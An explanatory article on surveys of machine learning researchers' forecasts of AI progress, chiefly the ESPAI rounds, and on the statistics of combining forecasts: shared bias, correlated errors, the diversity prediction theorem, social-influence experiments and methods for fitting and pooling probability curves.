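# Combining expert forecasts of AI progress, and bias in surveys of machine learning researchers

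## What the surveys ask and what they report

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of machine learning researchers about when AI will reach certain abilities and what will follow. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that their combined answers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2047 and of "full automation of labor" (FAOL) by 2116.

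Both dates are aggregate forecasts, computed from many people's separate forecasts. How far to trust such a figure depends partly on whether individual errors cancel when the forecasts are combined. It also depends on whom the organisers invite, who replies, and how the wording of the questions affects the answers. AI surveys are difficult on both counts, because the events may be decades away and the respondents have rarely been able to check whether their earlier forecasts were right.

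In the 2023 questionnaire, HLMI arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do each occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, respondents were to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Surgery would therefore count as automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than surgeons, even if hospitals still employed surgeons. The two milestones look nearly identical, yet the forecast dates are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why.

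### From an invitation to a published date

The survey team collected the names of roughly 21,800 researchers who had published in 2022 in six leading venues, five conferences (including the International Conference on Machine Learning) and one journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The team sent an announcement on 10 October 2023 and, on 15 October, an invitation to a survey on "the future of AI progress". It offered every invitee $50 or an equal charitable donation for taking part, after finding in a small pilot group that payment substantially raised the response rate. It sent four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October. The team received 2,778 responses from the 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered no questions.

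The survey covers many topics but takes a median of only 16 minutes, by the team's estimate, because the software gives each person a random selection of the questions. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rests on 1,714 usable answers and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) on 774. Each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch, received around 250 estimates. Grace notes in *FAQ*, a post defending the survey's method, that critics have mistaken these smaller numbers for people skipping questions. Because the questions are assigned at random, the smaller group that sees each one still represents everyone who replied.

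The survey also assigns her question format at random. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and state in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get fixed years and state how probable HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. For the other milestones, the last interval is 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. If she is in the first half and answers 5, 20 and 60, her three year-probability pairs are 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2083.

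A forecast here is a claim about the future with a probability, from 0 to 100%, for how strongly the respondent expects it to come true. Her 50% for 2043 means that she thinks HLMI is about as likely as not to arrive by that year, not that she predicts it will arrive in 2043. Her three pairs are points on a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that AI has reached the milestone by each year. Such a curve can never fall, since anything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2050, so the team threw out answers in which the probability went down over time. It kept answers of "never" and entered them as 100 million years.

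To fill in the years she left blank, the team fitted a smooth curve to her three points, using a gamma distribution (a standard family of curves for waiting times). It then averaged everyone's curves year by year. If her curve is at 50% in 2043 and two colleagues' curves are at 20% and 95%, the average for that year is 55%. With 1,714 curves in the actual average, hers counts for about 0.06%. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, the published date. For FAOL, the averaged curve reaches 10% in 2037. The 50% dates alone don't show how much of the probability lies far to either side of them.

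The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. A few very high answers can pull the mean well above it. In 2023, respondents gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9% that the long-run effect of HLMI will be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The 2047 date comes from an average of the respondents' probability curves, so half of them did not necessarily name an earlier year and half a later one. A reader could easily think they did, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls the date a "median estimate". Other ways of combining the answers give other dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, combines the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single estimate.

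### The main surveys side by side

The four ESPAI rounds are the easiest to compare with one another. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Two other surveys often cited alongside them used less demanding milestones. In a survey run in 2012 and 2013 and published in 2016 as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey about "human-level machine intelligence". This term has the same initials as ESPAI's milestone, but it requires machines to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas ESPAI requires every task.

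| Survey | Fieldwork | People asked | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 (different definition: most professions) | not asked |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 (also given as 2136) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | 2060 (different definition: over 90% of tasks) | not asked |
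| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 (also given as 2059) | 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 HLMI date is 2060 in the paper by Grace and colleagues and 2059 in a press report by Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site. The difference may just be rounding, since the paper also puts the 2022 forecast at 37 years, which gives 2059. For FAOL in 2016, the same paper has 2138 in a table and 2136 in the text. The number of people asked in 2022 is calculated from the 738 replies and the 17% response rate.

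The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's report, not the survey team's own paper, so they deserve a little more caution than the rest. A second press report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same fieldwork month and also says that about a tenth of those invited replied. The number of replies fell from 2,052 to 1,580 because the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The results were published only in September 2026, when, as Portfolio points out, the answers were already more than 18 months old, so even the newest ESPAI date reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

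Within ESPAI, the HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, and another five years earlier in the following round. Portfolio summarizes the series as a fall in the time remaining from 45 years to 18. Eight years passed between the first and last rounds, so an unchanged forecast of 2061 would still have reduced the time remaining from 45 years to 37. The forecast date itself moved 19 years earlier. The FAOL date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 (using the table's figure for 2016), then 48 years earlier in a single round.

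Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040, in the first row of the table, is earlier than any ESPAI date, but it is not part of the same series because they asked different people about an easier milestone. The table cannot separate the effects of those two differences from a real change of opinion between 2013 and 2016.

### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

Once an event has happened, or the deadline has passed without it, the simplest measure of a forecast is its squared error. This is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower scores are better. The same measure works for dates and quantities. A forecast that misses by ten years has a squared error of 100, and one that misses by twenty has 400. Because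 of the squaring, one large miss adds more to the total error than several small misses that add up to the same size.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Among all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about seven in ten occur. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose that five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives every event 50% is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events are likelier, and her average squared error is 0.25. A second forecaster gives 80% to five of the events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. He is also perfectly calibrated, but because he separates the likelier events from the less likely ones, his average squared error is only 0.16.

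Neither measure is yet much use for judging the dates in the table. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, and HLMI is one event. A 10% chance by 2027 would be a defensible forecast whether or not HLMI arrived by then, though less impressive if it did. The 39 narrower tasks are more useful here because the 2023 respondents gave all but six of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and a forecast about laundry folding can be checked long before one about all human labor.

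### Learning what researchers believe, and learning what will happen

People use these surveys for two purposes that need different evidence. The first is to find out what AI researchers currently think, as measured by the average answer if everyone in the relevant group replied. More replies tend to bring the estimate closer to that average, provided that the people who reply resemble those who don't. In Grace and colleagues' two survey rounds, the confidence interval around the averaged curve (the range that allows for chance in who was sampled) was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They warn that this reflects a larger sample, not "respondents' predictions converging". Individual opinions still varied very widely, even though the average was known more precisely.

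A survey can settle disputes about what researchers believe. In the example that matters most to Grace, the median researcher gives a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly severe. This disproves the claim, often assumed or stated outright by commentators, that nobody who works in AI worries about it as a threat to human existence. If that claim were true, the public would have good reason to relax. The survey disproves it even if 5% is a poor estimate of the danger, because the claim is about researchers' opinions.

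The second purpose is to find out when HLMI will arrive. Measuring opinion more exactly does not help with this if the opinion is mistaken. Wide disagreement is a useful finding for someone studying opinion, but for someone who wants a date it means that most respondents must be far off, since there will be only one date. The average might still be close, depending on whether their errors lie on both sides of the true date.

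The jump from 2060 to 2047 is good evidence that researchers' opinions shifted between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether 2047 was the better forecast. Respondents may have learned something important about how fast the technology was moving, or they may have overreacted together to one striking product, and the survey results would be the same either way.

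Grace and colleagues, who organise the surveys, write that the answers "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth" and call them one piece of the puzzle. The respondents are experts in AI research who have watched the technology develop, but they may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect its pace. Grace argues for listening to them anyway, because a government deciding whether to hurry a technology along or regulate it already relies on some guess about the future. Where no trustworthy quantitative model exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide. That claim is modest and plausible, but the size of the survey cannot establish that the guesses are more accurate.

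A survey can measure researchers' opinions well and still predict poorly, or the reverse. If all 20,000 invited authors had replied, the result would have been an exact record of their opinion but might still have missed the arrival of HLMI by half a century. A small, unrepresentative group of volunteers might get the year right while misrepresenting their colleagues' views. Whether the 2047 date is accurate is therefore a separate question from whether it reflects the belief of the whole group or only of the 15% who answered.

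## What averaging removes and what it leaves

The best-known evidence that a crowd's average can be accurate comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England. Visitors paid sixpence to guess an ox's weight after slaughter and dressing, and the closest guesses won prizes. Francis Galton, a statistician, discarded thirteen defective or illegible cards and analysed the other 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported a middle guess of 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%. Many individual guesses were much further off, with a quarter below 1,162 lb and another quarter above 1,236 lb.

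Galton copied both figures slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found a median of 1,208 lb and a true weight of 1,197 lb, so the median was 11 lb too high. The mean, which Galton published only after a reader wrote to *Nature* about it, was 1,197 lb, exactly right. The standard deviation of the guesses (roughly, their typical distance from the mean) was about 62 lb. If 787 people guess independently with that spread, and have no common tendency to guess high or low, their mean should typically be about 2 lb from the true weight, so an error of zero was only a little lucky.

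Conditions at Plymouth were good. Galton thought the judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory", the prize gave people a reason to try, and some of the competitors were butchers and farmers with long experience of judging cattle. Researchers who forecast HLMI have heard others' opinions about it for years, and they have no past cases of its arrival to learn from.

### The error of an average

Suppose that n forecasters each name a year for the same event, which actually happens in year T. Write forecaster i's answer as

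xᵢ = T + b + eᵢ

Here b is the shared bias, the average error of forecasters of this kind over many similar questions. If b is 10, they tend to put events ten years too late. The individual error eᵢ is the remaining error, which averages zero over many questions and has standard deviation σ.

Individual errors need not be independent. The error correlation ρ measures how far any two forecasters' errors tend to move together, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical errors). When ρ is above zero, eᵢ has two parts:

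eᵢ = c + uᵢ

The common part c is the same for everyone on a given question but changes from one question to the next. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is ρσ². The other part, uᵢ, is noise in the strict sense, which has variance (1−ρ)σ² and is unrelated to other forecasters' noise.

Now average the n answers. Everyone's answer contains the same b and the same c, so both come through the averaging untouched. The noise mostly cancels. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of n noise terms has variance n(1−ρ)σ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². That leaves (1−ρ)σ²/n. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

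b² + σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, uses the same formula in lecture slides, with the covariance of two forecasters' errors in place of ρσ². As n grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and the expected squared error approaches b² + ρσ², so adding forecasters cannot reduce it below that level.

This example assumes a shared bias of 10 years and a spread of 30 years. The table gives the typical error of the average in years, measured as the square root of the expected squared error.

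| Forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 16.5 | 20.8 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 14.1 | 19.4 |
| 2,778 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 19.2 |

Averaging is clearly worth doing, since even at ρ = 0.3, combining ten forecasts cuts the typical error by a third. But nearly all of the gain comes from the first forecasters added. At ρ = 0.1, going from 100 people to 2,778, the size of the 2023 ESPAI, reduces the typical error by a little over three months.

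The same reasoning applies to probabilities. ESPAI's published curve is a plain average of the respondents' probabilities for each year, so for any year, T becomes 1 if HLMI has arrived by then and 0 if it has not. If most respondents put the probability of HLMI by 2040 too high, their average will be too high as well.

### How many forecasters a survey really has

Another way to express the cost of correlation is to ask how many independent forecasters would do as well as the actual group. If m independent forecasters have the same spread σ, the variance of their average is σ²/m. Setting this equal to σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n] and solving for m gives the effective number:

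m = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

For 2,778 people at ρ = 0.1, the effective number is about 10. This agrees with the table, where ten independent forecasters and 2,778 correlated ones both have a typical error of 13.8 years. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 10 at ρ = 0.1 and about 3.3 at ρ = 0.3. The 738 respondents of the 2022 ESPAI would have had an effective number of 9.9 at ρ = 0.1, so nearly quadrupling the sample in 2023 would have added less than a tenth of one independent forecaster. Even at ρ = 0.01, a correlation that would be hard to notice in practice, the effective number for 2,778 people is only about 97.

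Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for information sources in general. They focused on errors with a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several related quantities), which they considered a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on the precision of the combined information "tend to be remarkably low". The value of each added source can fall quickly, and even an unlimited number of sources can be worth much less than knowing the answer. A later note in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), calls the result surprising in its subtitle.

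The effective number reflects only the correlated part of the error, not the bias b, so a group with an effective number of 10 can do much worse than ten unbiased forecasters would.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range of ρ for people in forecasting crowds, citing earlier work by Mannes and colleagues. In that range, 2,778 people would be worth between 3 and 10 independent ones. Spiro tested three older language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together were worth about 1.2 independent models. Neither figure describes AI researchers' forecasts of AI, so the 0.1 in the worked example is an assumption. It is at the low end of Spiro's range, which makes it fairly favorable to averaging.

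### The diversity prediction theorem

The error formula describes what to expect over many questions. Page's slides also contain an exact result for any single set of forecasts, which he calls the diversity prediction theorem. If x̄ is the average of the forecasts, then

(x̄ − T)² = (1/n)Σ(xᵢ − T)² − (1/n)Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasters minus the group's diversity. Diversity here means the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean.

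The proof takes a few lines. Each forecaster's error is her distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth:

xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − T)² = (xᵢ − x̄)² + 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − T) + (x̄ − T)²

Averaging this over all the forecasters removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The average individual error therefore equals the diversity plus the collective error, which is the theorem rearranged.

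Suppose three forecasters predict 2030, 2040 and 2080, and the event happens in 2035. They miss by 5, 5 and 45 years, so their average squared error is (25 + 25 + 2,025)/3, or about 692. The mean forecast is 2050. The three forecasts lie 20, 10 and 30 years from it, so their diversity is (400 + 100 + 900)/3, or about 467. By the theorem, the squared error of the mean forecast is 692 − 467 = 225, which matches the square of the 15 years between 2050 and 2035.

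Diversity can't be negative, so the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual forecasts, and it is smaller if any two of them differ. The average can still be less accurate than most of the individual forecasts. Here, two of the three forecasters were only 5 years out, while the average was 15 years out because the third said 2080.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar result. In the experiment, 144 participants at ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, estimated six quantities, including the population density of Switzerland. The true figure was 184 people per square kilometre, but the mean of the first estimates was 2,644 because a few people guessed enormous numbers. Across the six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate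 in only 21% of cases. The theorem still held because those few guesses also raised the average individual error.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how far the average can be from the truth. If the event happens in 2100 and the three forecasts stay the same, the average individual error rises to 2,967, the diversity is still 467, and the collective error is 2,500. The average again does better than its typical member, but it is 50 years off. The theorem would hold just as well for three dates picked at random, so it is a poor argument for deferring to a group. The blog post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* strongly objects to using it that way.

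The theorem also does not mean that a more diverse group is more accurate. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that this follows only when the two groups have the same average individual error, and adding diversity often raises the individual errors too. In the example in which the event happens in 2035, adding a fourth forecaster who says 2200 raises the diversity almost tenfold, from 467 to 4,569. It also moves the mean forecast to the middle of 2087 and increases the error of the average from 15 years to more than 52. Romaniega (2023), a mathematical critique of claims for the benefits of diversity, also stresses that ability and diversity play unequal parts in the theorem.

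The theorem compares the average with a forecaster picked at random. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) analysed crowds whose members may be biased and may not be independent, and showed that a simple average does not always beat a person chosen some other way, for instance for skill. They also proved that some rule for combining the judgments, fixed in advance, will always do better than that person. Choosing such a rule requires knowledge about the forecasters that a one-off survey may not supply.

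### Why a survey cannot measure its own shared error

ESPAI's organisers can calculate the diversity of their respondents' forecasts as soon as the survey closes. They can't calculate the other two terms in the theorem until the event happens, because both depend on T, which is unknown until then.

The same obstacle shows up in the error formula. Subtract one forecaster's answer from another's:

xᵢ − xⱼ = (T + b + c + uᵢ) − (T + b + c + uⱼ) = uᵢ − uⱼ

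Disagreement between respondents depends only on the noise, because the true date, the shared bias and the common part of the error cancel out when answers are compared. If every respondent in the 2023 survey had added 30 years to her answer, the published date would have been 30 years later and the disagreement would have been the same. More sophisticated statistics don't help, because the answers contain no information about whether the group is centred on the true date.

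Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, met this limit in a field where outcomes were available. They used four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, with thousands of participants and hundreds of questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. Because the questions had resolved, they could separate bias from noise, and they found that simple averaging improves accuracy "almost entirely by reducing noise". They also explain that nobody can estimate the bias in a single round of forecasts before the outcomes are known, since bias is a systematic departure from how often the events actually happen. (They treat lack of information as a third source of error, which matters for corrections for overlapping evidence.)

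A confidence interval also doesn't reflect bias that respondents share, because statisticians calculate it from the disagreement among them. With a spread of 30 years and independent errors, the 95% interval extends about 2.2 years either side of the average for 738 forecasts and 1.1 years for 2,778. If the shared bias is 10 years, halving the interval reduces the typical error of the forecast by only about sixteen days, and the true date lies far outside both intervals. The narrower band around the 2023 curve, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample, is therefore no reason to be more confident about when HLMI will arrive.

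A survey can still reveal a large error shared by its respondents if it includes two questions about the same thing. In 2023, the estimated dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. If the two milestones arrive at around the same time, as their definitions imply, at least one of these dates must be off by 34 years or more. A larger sample would have made both estimates more precise without closing the gap. The gap is probably the best evidence within ESPAI that shared error can be very large. It doesn't show which date is worse, or whether that date is too early or too late, and respondents may have thought the two milestones less closely related than the definitions suggest.

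### What could make AI researchers err together

Some shared error is unavoidable because some events are unforeseeable. If a war halts chip production and delays HLMI by 15 years, the error in every earlier forecast shifts by 15 years in the same direction, whether or not the forecasters reached their views independently. Such surprises also account for part of the correlation that Spiro measured, because they push all the forecasters' errors in the same direction. The HLMI question in ESPAI removes some of this risk by including an instruction to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL question has no such instruction.

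Respondents also react to the same news, such as the launch of ChatGPT. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI date moved earlier, and so did the forecasts for all four occupations that Grace and colleagues asked about, from truck driver to AI researcher. This is good evidence that researchers' forecasts move together, but weaker evidence that their errors do, since the news may have made everyone more accurate. The forecasts also moved less uniformly than a general change of mood would suggest. Of the forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was only one year.

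Common training is a plausible source of shared error, and the survey offers some indirect evidence of this. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. There will be only one arrival date, so at least one group must be biased early or late. The reason could be education, culture or something else associated with the place of study. Averaging over both groups will cancel their biases only if the groups happen to lie on opposite sides of the true date in the right proportions.

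The 2023 survey added researchers from four publication venues to the two that the 2022 survey had covered, and the added researchers held similar opinions to the rest. They may have agreed because they had the same good evidence, or because researchers in all six venues learn the same methods, follow the same benchmarks and pick up the same assumptions about how fast the field moves. The survey results are consistent with both explanations, so it is still a conjecture that a common education biases the forecast dates.

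The influence of published forecasts is also conjecture. A researcher who has never thought carefully about HLMI may remember a date from an earlier ESPAI round, a well-known colleague or a newspaper, and adjust from there. If thousands of people start from the same few dates, their answers will share any error in those dates. Language models could have a similar effect on people who consult them before answering. Spiro looked for this among forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from both moving towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so the result doesn't rule out an influence.

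### What happens when people see one another's estimates

Lorenz and colleagues directly tested the influence of other people's estimates. Their participants sat in separate cubicles, in twelve sessions of twelve people, and answered each question five times. Depending on the question, they saw nothing between rounds, the average of the group's previous estimates, or every member's estimates. The team paid them for accuracy and gave no reward for agreement.

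Seeing the others' estimates strongly reduced the diversity of the group's estimates without significantly reducing its collective error, which the team measured on a logarithmic scale so that a few huge guesses would not dominate. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. With the twelve estimates ranked by size, a range centred on the middle had to extend about one estimate further on each side to include it. Participants' confidence rose relative to that of people who had seen no one else's estimates.

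The first estimates also clearly show a shared bias. Their geometric mean, which averages them on a logarithmic scale, was between 12% and 55% below the true value on all six questions. When participants saw the ordinary mean, which was far too high, the group's error fell slightly because the two biases partly offset each other. Lorenz and colleagues explain that the inflated mean pulled the low estimates up towards the truth.

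Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the individual participants had become more accurate. The experimenters agreed in *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, 2011), which points out that this follows from the diversity prediction theorem: if the collective error stays the same while diversity falls, the average individual error must fall by the same amount. Both descriptions of the data are therefore correct. A participant can improve her own estimate by looking at the others', but someone who plans to average all twelve gains almost nothing from letting participants look, and loses the warning that wide disagreement would have given.

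Other experiments have found improvements in the group's average. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) report that social influence reliably improved group accuracy in decentralised networks, where no individual has outsized influence. Their *Reply to Bruggeman* (2017) explains that the average can move towards the truth if people with accurate estimates put more weight on their own opinion and people with poor estimates give way more easily. This requires people to have some sense of how good their own estimates are, which is easier for everyday quantities than for the date of an unprecedented technology.

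The largest reanalysis covers four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those of Lorenz and Becker. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) found that whether communication helps depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Groups that did not communicate had smaller errors when the estimates roughly followed a bell curve. Communication helped when a few estimates were extremely high, because it reduced their effect on the average. This may partly explain the conflict with Lorenz and colleagues, whose logarithmic measure had already reduced the influence of extreme guesses, leaving less for communication to improve.

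Forecasts of HLMI also have a long tail of very late dates, which on this evidence might favour some exchange of views. But the experiments used questions with a known numerical answer, and participants revised their estimates within a single session, whereas AI researchers have been influencing one another for years before they take the survey. ESPAI already assigns question formats at random, and it could also show a random half of its respondents the previous round's date before they answer. Comparing the two halves would measure how strongly a published forecast influences the next one, but not whether it moves answers closer to the right date.

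## Turning many answers into one curve

Each ESPAI respondent supplies three points. To produce a forecast for every year, the survey team fits a curve to each person's points and then combines the curves. In 2024, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, trying different choices at both steps. How he fitted the individual curves made almost no difference to the combined forecast. The rule for combining them mattered much more, and so did the decision to report HLMI and FAOL separately. When he merged the two questions, the resulting curve reached 50% in 2073, 26 years after the published HLMI date.

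### Fitting a curve to three points

The team can't average the raw answers, because half the respondents named years and half named probabilities. Fitting a curve to each person's answers puts them all in the same form. It also makes the survey rounds comparable, since "within 20 years" meant "by 2042" in one round and "by 2043" in the next.

Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, which spreads the probability of arrival over the years after the survey according to the formula

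f(t) = tᵏ⁻¹ e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θᵏ)

Here t is the number of years since the survey, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The cumulative curve at year t is the area under f from 0 to t. The curve has two free parameters. The scale θ stretches or shrinks it in time, and the shape k controls how tightly the probability clusters.

A curve with only two adjustable numbers, k and θ, generally can't match three points exactly. Changing θ multiplies all three years by the same factor, so the ratios between them depend on k alone. For the respondent who gave 10%, 50% and 90% for 5, 20 and 60 years, the 50% year is four times the 10% year, which requires a k of about 1.52. Putting the 50% point at 20 years then requires a θ of about 16.7. Her first two answers therefore determine both numbers, and the curve reaches 90% after about 52.5 years regardless of her third answer.

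Since the curve usually has to miss somewhere, the team chose the k and θ that give the smallest total squared error,

Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability she stated and p̂ᵢ is the curve's probability for the same year. For this respondent the damage is slight. A curve through her first two points gives 93% at 60 years instead of 90%.

Adamczewski found much worse cases. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand. The squared error is still small, because the curve is only ten percentage points too high, and a curve at 60% instead of 50% would have the same error. When a gamma curve can't match all three points, the smallest total error often comes from fitting two of them well and the third badly. In the poor fits that Adamczewski examined among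 people who named years, the badly fitted point was always the 10% or the 90% one.

He recommends a different measure of error, the log loss:

−Σ[pᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

Log loss penalises a curve heavily for being nearly certain where the respondent was not. After subtracting the loss that would remain even with a perfect fit, a curve that turns a respondent's 90% into 99.98% is penalised about 26 times as much as one that turns 50% into 60%. Adamczewski's informal check suggests that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers, though most of the other fits were close to those from log loss.

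He also replaced the gamma distribution with "flexible" curves that pass exactly through all three points. These are his own proprietary invention, although he has published the fitted curves. Neither change had much effect on the combined forecast, nor did using several other standard families of curves. He thinks this may be because most of the gamma fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand it. The problems with the gamma fits therefore make little difference to the published dates, even though the fits misrepresented some respondents' views.

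### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

To combine a set of curves into one, ESPAI's organisers fix a year and average the probabilities the curves give for it. They could instead fix a probability, such as 50%, and average the years in which the curves reach it.

Suppose one forecaster's probability rises in a straight line from zero today to 100% in 20 years, and another's rises the same way but takes 100 years. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve that reaches 50% after about 17 years, when the first forecaster is at 83% and the second at 17%. Averaging the years in which they reach each probability gives a curve that reaches 50% after 30 years, halfway between 10 and 50. Averaging probabilities also gives a much wider curve, which rises from 10% to 90% between years 3 and 80, compared with years 6 and 54 when averaging years.

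If the second forecaster's line instead takes 10,000 years to reach 100%, the average probability still reaches 50% after 20 years, but the average time at which each forecaster reaches 50% jumps to 2,505 years. Because probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, one person among a thousand can move the average probability by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Years have no upper limit, so one person can raise their average by any amount.

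In the 2023 data, among respondents who named years for HLMI, the median answer for a 90% chance was 50 years and the mean was 457,000 years. If 860 people replied, for example, four answers of 100 million years would produce a mean of about that size. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was 784,000. A mean of years is useless here, and capping the largest answers would only make the result depend on the cap.

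The median doesn't have this problem, and it gives the same curve in both directions. Adamczewski believed that this was a theorem but had not seen a proof. For an odd number of respondents, a short one is available. The median probability in 2050 is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the respondents' curves have reached 50% by 2050. That is the same as saying that more than half of their 50% years are 2050 or earlier, which is exactly when the median year is 2050 or earlier. The argument works for any other year and probability. (With an even number, the median is usually the midpoint of the two middle values, and the two directions can differ slightly.)

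Other surveys often report the median of the years directly. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives a median estimate of a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 panel survey, the median expert gives a 50% probability that by 2030 AI will succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Neither survey's results are directly comparable with ESPAI's 2047, which comes from averaged probabilities. The 2023 ESPAI respondents who named years for HLMI had a median of 20 years for a 50% chance, or 2043. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a later date, and the published date combines the two groups.

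### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

A third way to combine probabilities is to convert them to odds, take the geometric mean of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Forecasts of 10% and 1% become odds of 1/9 and 1/99. The product of these odds is 1/891, and its square root is about 1/29.8, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2%.

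Adamczewski uses the pairs in the first two rows of the table to show how this differs from ordinary averaging. The median of two forecasts is their midpoint, so the last two rows add a third forecaster, who says 20%.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10%, 20% | 10.3% | 10% | 6.1% |
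| 0.1%, 10%, 20% | 10.0% | 10% | 2.9% |

A forecaster who moves from 1% to 0.1% now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The arithmetic mean barely changes, and with three forecasters the median doesn't change at all, but the geometric mean of odds falls by half or more.

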